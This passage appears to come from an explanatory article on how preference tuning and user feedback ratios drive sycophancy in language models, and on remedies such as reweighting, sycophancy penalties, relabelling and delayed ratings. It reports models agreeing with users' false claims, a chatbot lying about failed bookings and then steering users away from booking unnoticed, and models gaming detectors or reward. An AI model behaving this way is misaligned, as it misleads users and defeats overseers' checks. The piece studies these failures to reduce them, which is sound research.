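| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference tuning raised the rate of sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was only +0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on the third test, raising every model's rate by at least 27 points. One of the largest increases after supervised fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that follows preference tuning and doesn't directly use anyone's approval. It raised Olmo's rate of echoing opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

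These results seem to conflict with those of Blank and colleagues, who nearly tripled the rate at which an Olmo model gave in to users by training it on preference pairs. Differences in the tests may explain part of the conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that how often a model changes its answers depends on both how strongly a user's claim moves it and how certain it was initially. Post-training mostly changes this initial certainty, so a model could switch answers less often after training simply because it is more certain of them.

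The three models also learned from preference pairs, not from users' thumbs-up, so Yang and colleagues' findings don't rule out OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. But the findings do mean that a developer who finds a sycophantic model shouldn't assume that user ratings caused the sycophancy. If the model was already agreeable when users rated it, its feedback log will contain many approved agreeable answers whether or not users like agreement.

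### How to test the ratio by itself

No published experiment appears to have varied the share of approving feedback while holding fixed what users approve of. Researchers could start with a large pool of rated answers to prompts in which users state a true or false claim. They would then randomly draw equal-sized training sets from the pool, with approvals and disapprovals in ratios of 9:1, 1:1 and 1:9. Random drawing keeps the share of approved answers that agree with the user the same across the sets, and does the same for disapproved answers.

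The one-trait model gives a surprising prediction for the earlier example, in which agreeing answers received 490 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down and the others received 410 and 90. Agreeing answers make up 54% of the approved examples and 10% of the disapproved ones. For a model that agrees with users half the time, the first push towards agreement would be:

| Approved : disapproved | Push from approvals | Push from disapprovals | Total |
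|---|---|---|---|
| 900 : 100 | +40 | +40 | +80 |
| 500 : 500 | +22 | +200 | +222 |
| 100 : 900 | +4 | +360 | +364 |

Mostly disapproving feedback pushes models most strongly towards sycophancy. Thumbs-up went almost equally to answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, while nine in ten thumbs-down went to answers that didn't, so each thumbs-down contains more information about what users dislike. If users instead gave thumbs-up rarely, and mainly to flattery, mostly approving feedback would have the stronger effect.

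A second group of training sets would use ratings unrelated to agreement. Any difference in results between ratios in this group would come from the number of approvals alone. The researchers should run both groups with the model's own answers and with another model's, because the theory predicts that the number of approvals alone has an effect only with another model's answers. They should also compare the trained models at equal distances from the reference model, since some ratios may just move the policy further. Finally, they should measure agreement with true and false claims separately, so that a model that only learns to agree with correct users doesn't count as sycophantic.

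### Why reweighting cannot remove a preference for flattery

A class weight treats flattering and frank answers alike, so it can't change the fact that, in the example, users approved of 98% of agreeing answers and 82% of the others. With $\lambda_D$ fixed at 1, the one-trait model would end up at the following rates of agreement, having started at 50%:

| Weight on disapprovals ($\lambda_U$) | Final rate of agreement |
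|---|---|
| 0 | 54% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 9 | 100% |

Even if the developer discards every thumbs-down, the model's rate of agreement with users rises to the rate among the approved answers. Giving thumbs-downs any weight raises the final rate further, because most of them penalise disagreement. A weight of 9, which balances approval and disapproval, gives the worst result because it removes the limit set by imitating approved answers.

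*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that more preference data can't remove sycophancy, because annotators' choices don't separate better answers from more agreeable ones. The paper is right that more data won't help, since a larger sample with the same bias only gives a more precise estimate of biased preferences. But it attributes the problem to positive preferences in particular, and users can show the same bias when they disapprove, for example by giving a thumbs-down to an accurate correction.

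Weights can help if they depend on the answer as well as the label. In the example, a developer could weight the 10 disapproved agreeing answers by 5 and the approved agreeing answers by 0.92, and weight the 90 other disapproved answers by 0.56 and the other approved answers by 1.10. Both kinds of answer would then have a weighted approval rate of 90%, so approval would no longer be correlated with agreement. The overall ratio would still be nine to one.

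Applying these weights to every prompt would also remove users' justified approval of answers that agree with correct claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose auditing and reweighting preference data by factors that include the validity and content of the user's claim. A developer could then correct the bias only where the model should disagree. Someone would have to judge the claims, though, and in the example the method would place a large weight on just ten ratings.

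### Remedies that change what earns approval

Longer-term measures of satisfaction change the correlation between approval and sycophancy if people come to regret an answer they liked at first. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The low ratings from Claude users who regretted their actions support this approach, but delayed ratings wouldn't help with users who never discover that a belief is false. Continued use is a poor substitute for considered satisfaction. In Meta's data, a 10-point rise in a new user's rate of Love Reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of remaining active in the second week, so rewarding retention could favour the same cheerful tone. Delayed ratings are useful because they can weaken the link between approval and sycophancy, whether they raise or lower the share of approving feedback.

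A separate penalty for sycophancy leaves users' ratings, and so their ratio, untouched and changes the total reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops preference tuning from increasing agreement with false claims. With $\beta$ as the price of drift, the developer subtracts

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]}$$

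from the reward of every response that endorses the user's mistake, or nothing if the formula gives a negative number. The averages are over the starting model's responses to one prompt. If every endorsement has a reward of 2 and every correction a reward of 1, the penalty is 1. Suppose instead that half of the endorsements have a reward of 3 and half a reward of 0, while every correction has a reward of 2. The endorsements then average only 1.5, but with $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is still 0.65, because optimisation would pick out the endorsements with the highest reward.

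The penalty only keeps sycophancy from increasing. If supervised fine-tuning has already made the model sycophantic, as in the open models above, reducing it would take a larger penalty. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement with false claims, and the model may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false claim through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$.

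A simpler way to change the reward is to prompt the reward model for truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-$N$ sampling selected less sycophantic answers with this altered reward model than with the original. When a deliberately sycophantic model produced 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions, the original reward model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have done so only about 25% of the time, when no truthful response was available.

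Correcting labels can change both the ratio and the correlation. Before training, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. In another version, they moved these conversations to the disapproved examples, which lowers the approval share and explicitly penalises flattery. Both approaches often reduced harmful behaviour, but neither was clearly better. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini failed to catch. Mixing in safety data was less effective, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It improved scores on the sycophancy benchmarks without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on those scores might think the problem was solved.

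Developers can also change who judges the answers. The near-zero gap in Community Alignment suggests that some groups of annotators, under some instructions, don't favour unwarranted agreement. AI judges can replace human annotators, but their instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with grading criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played those values down.

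Finally, a developer can give user ratings less influence over the total reward. This limits how far training can follow the ratings, although the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down and the qualities they correlate with stay the same. Meta's researchers preferred a weight of 0.1 on Love Reactions to one of 0.3 because it reduced helpfulness much less and produced no visible reward hacking. They also suggested using the Love reward only for responses that already score well on helpfulness, so that a warm goodbye would earn nothing extra when the user still needed an answer.
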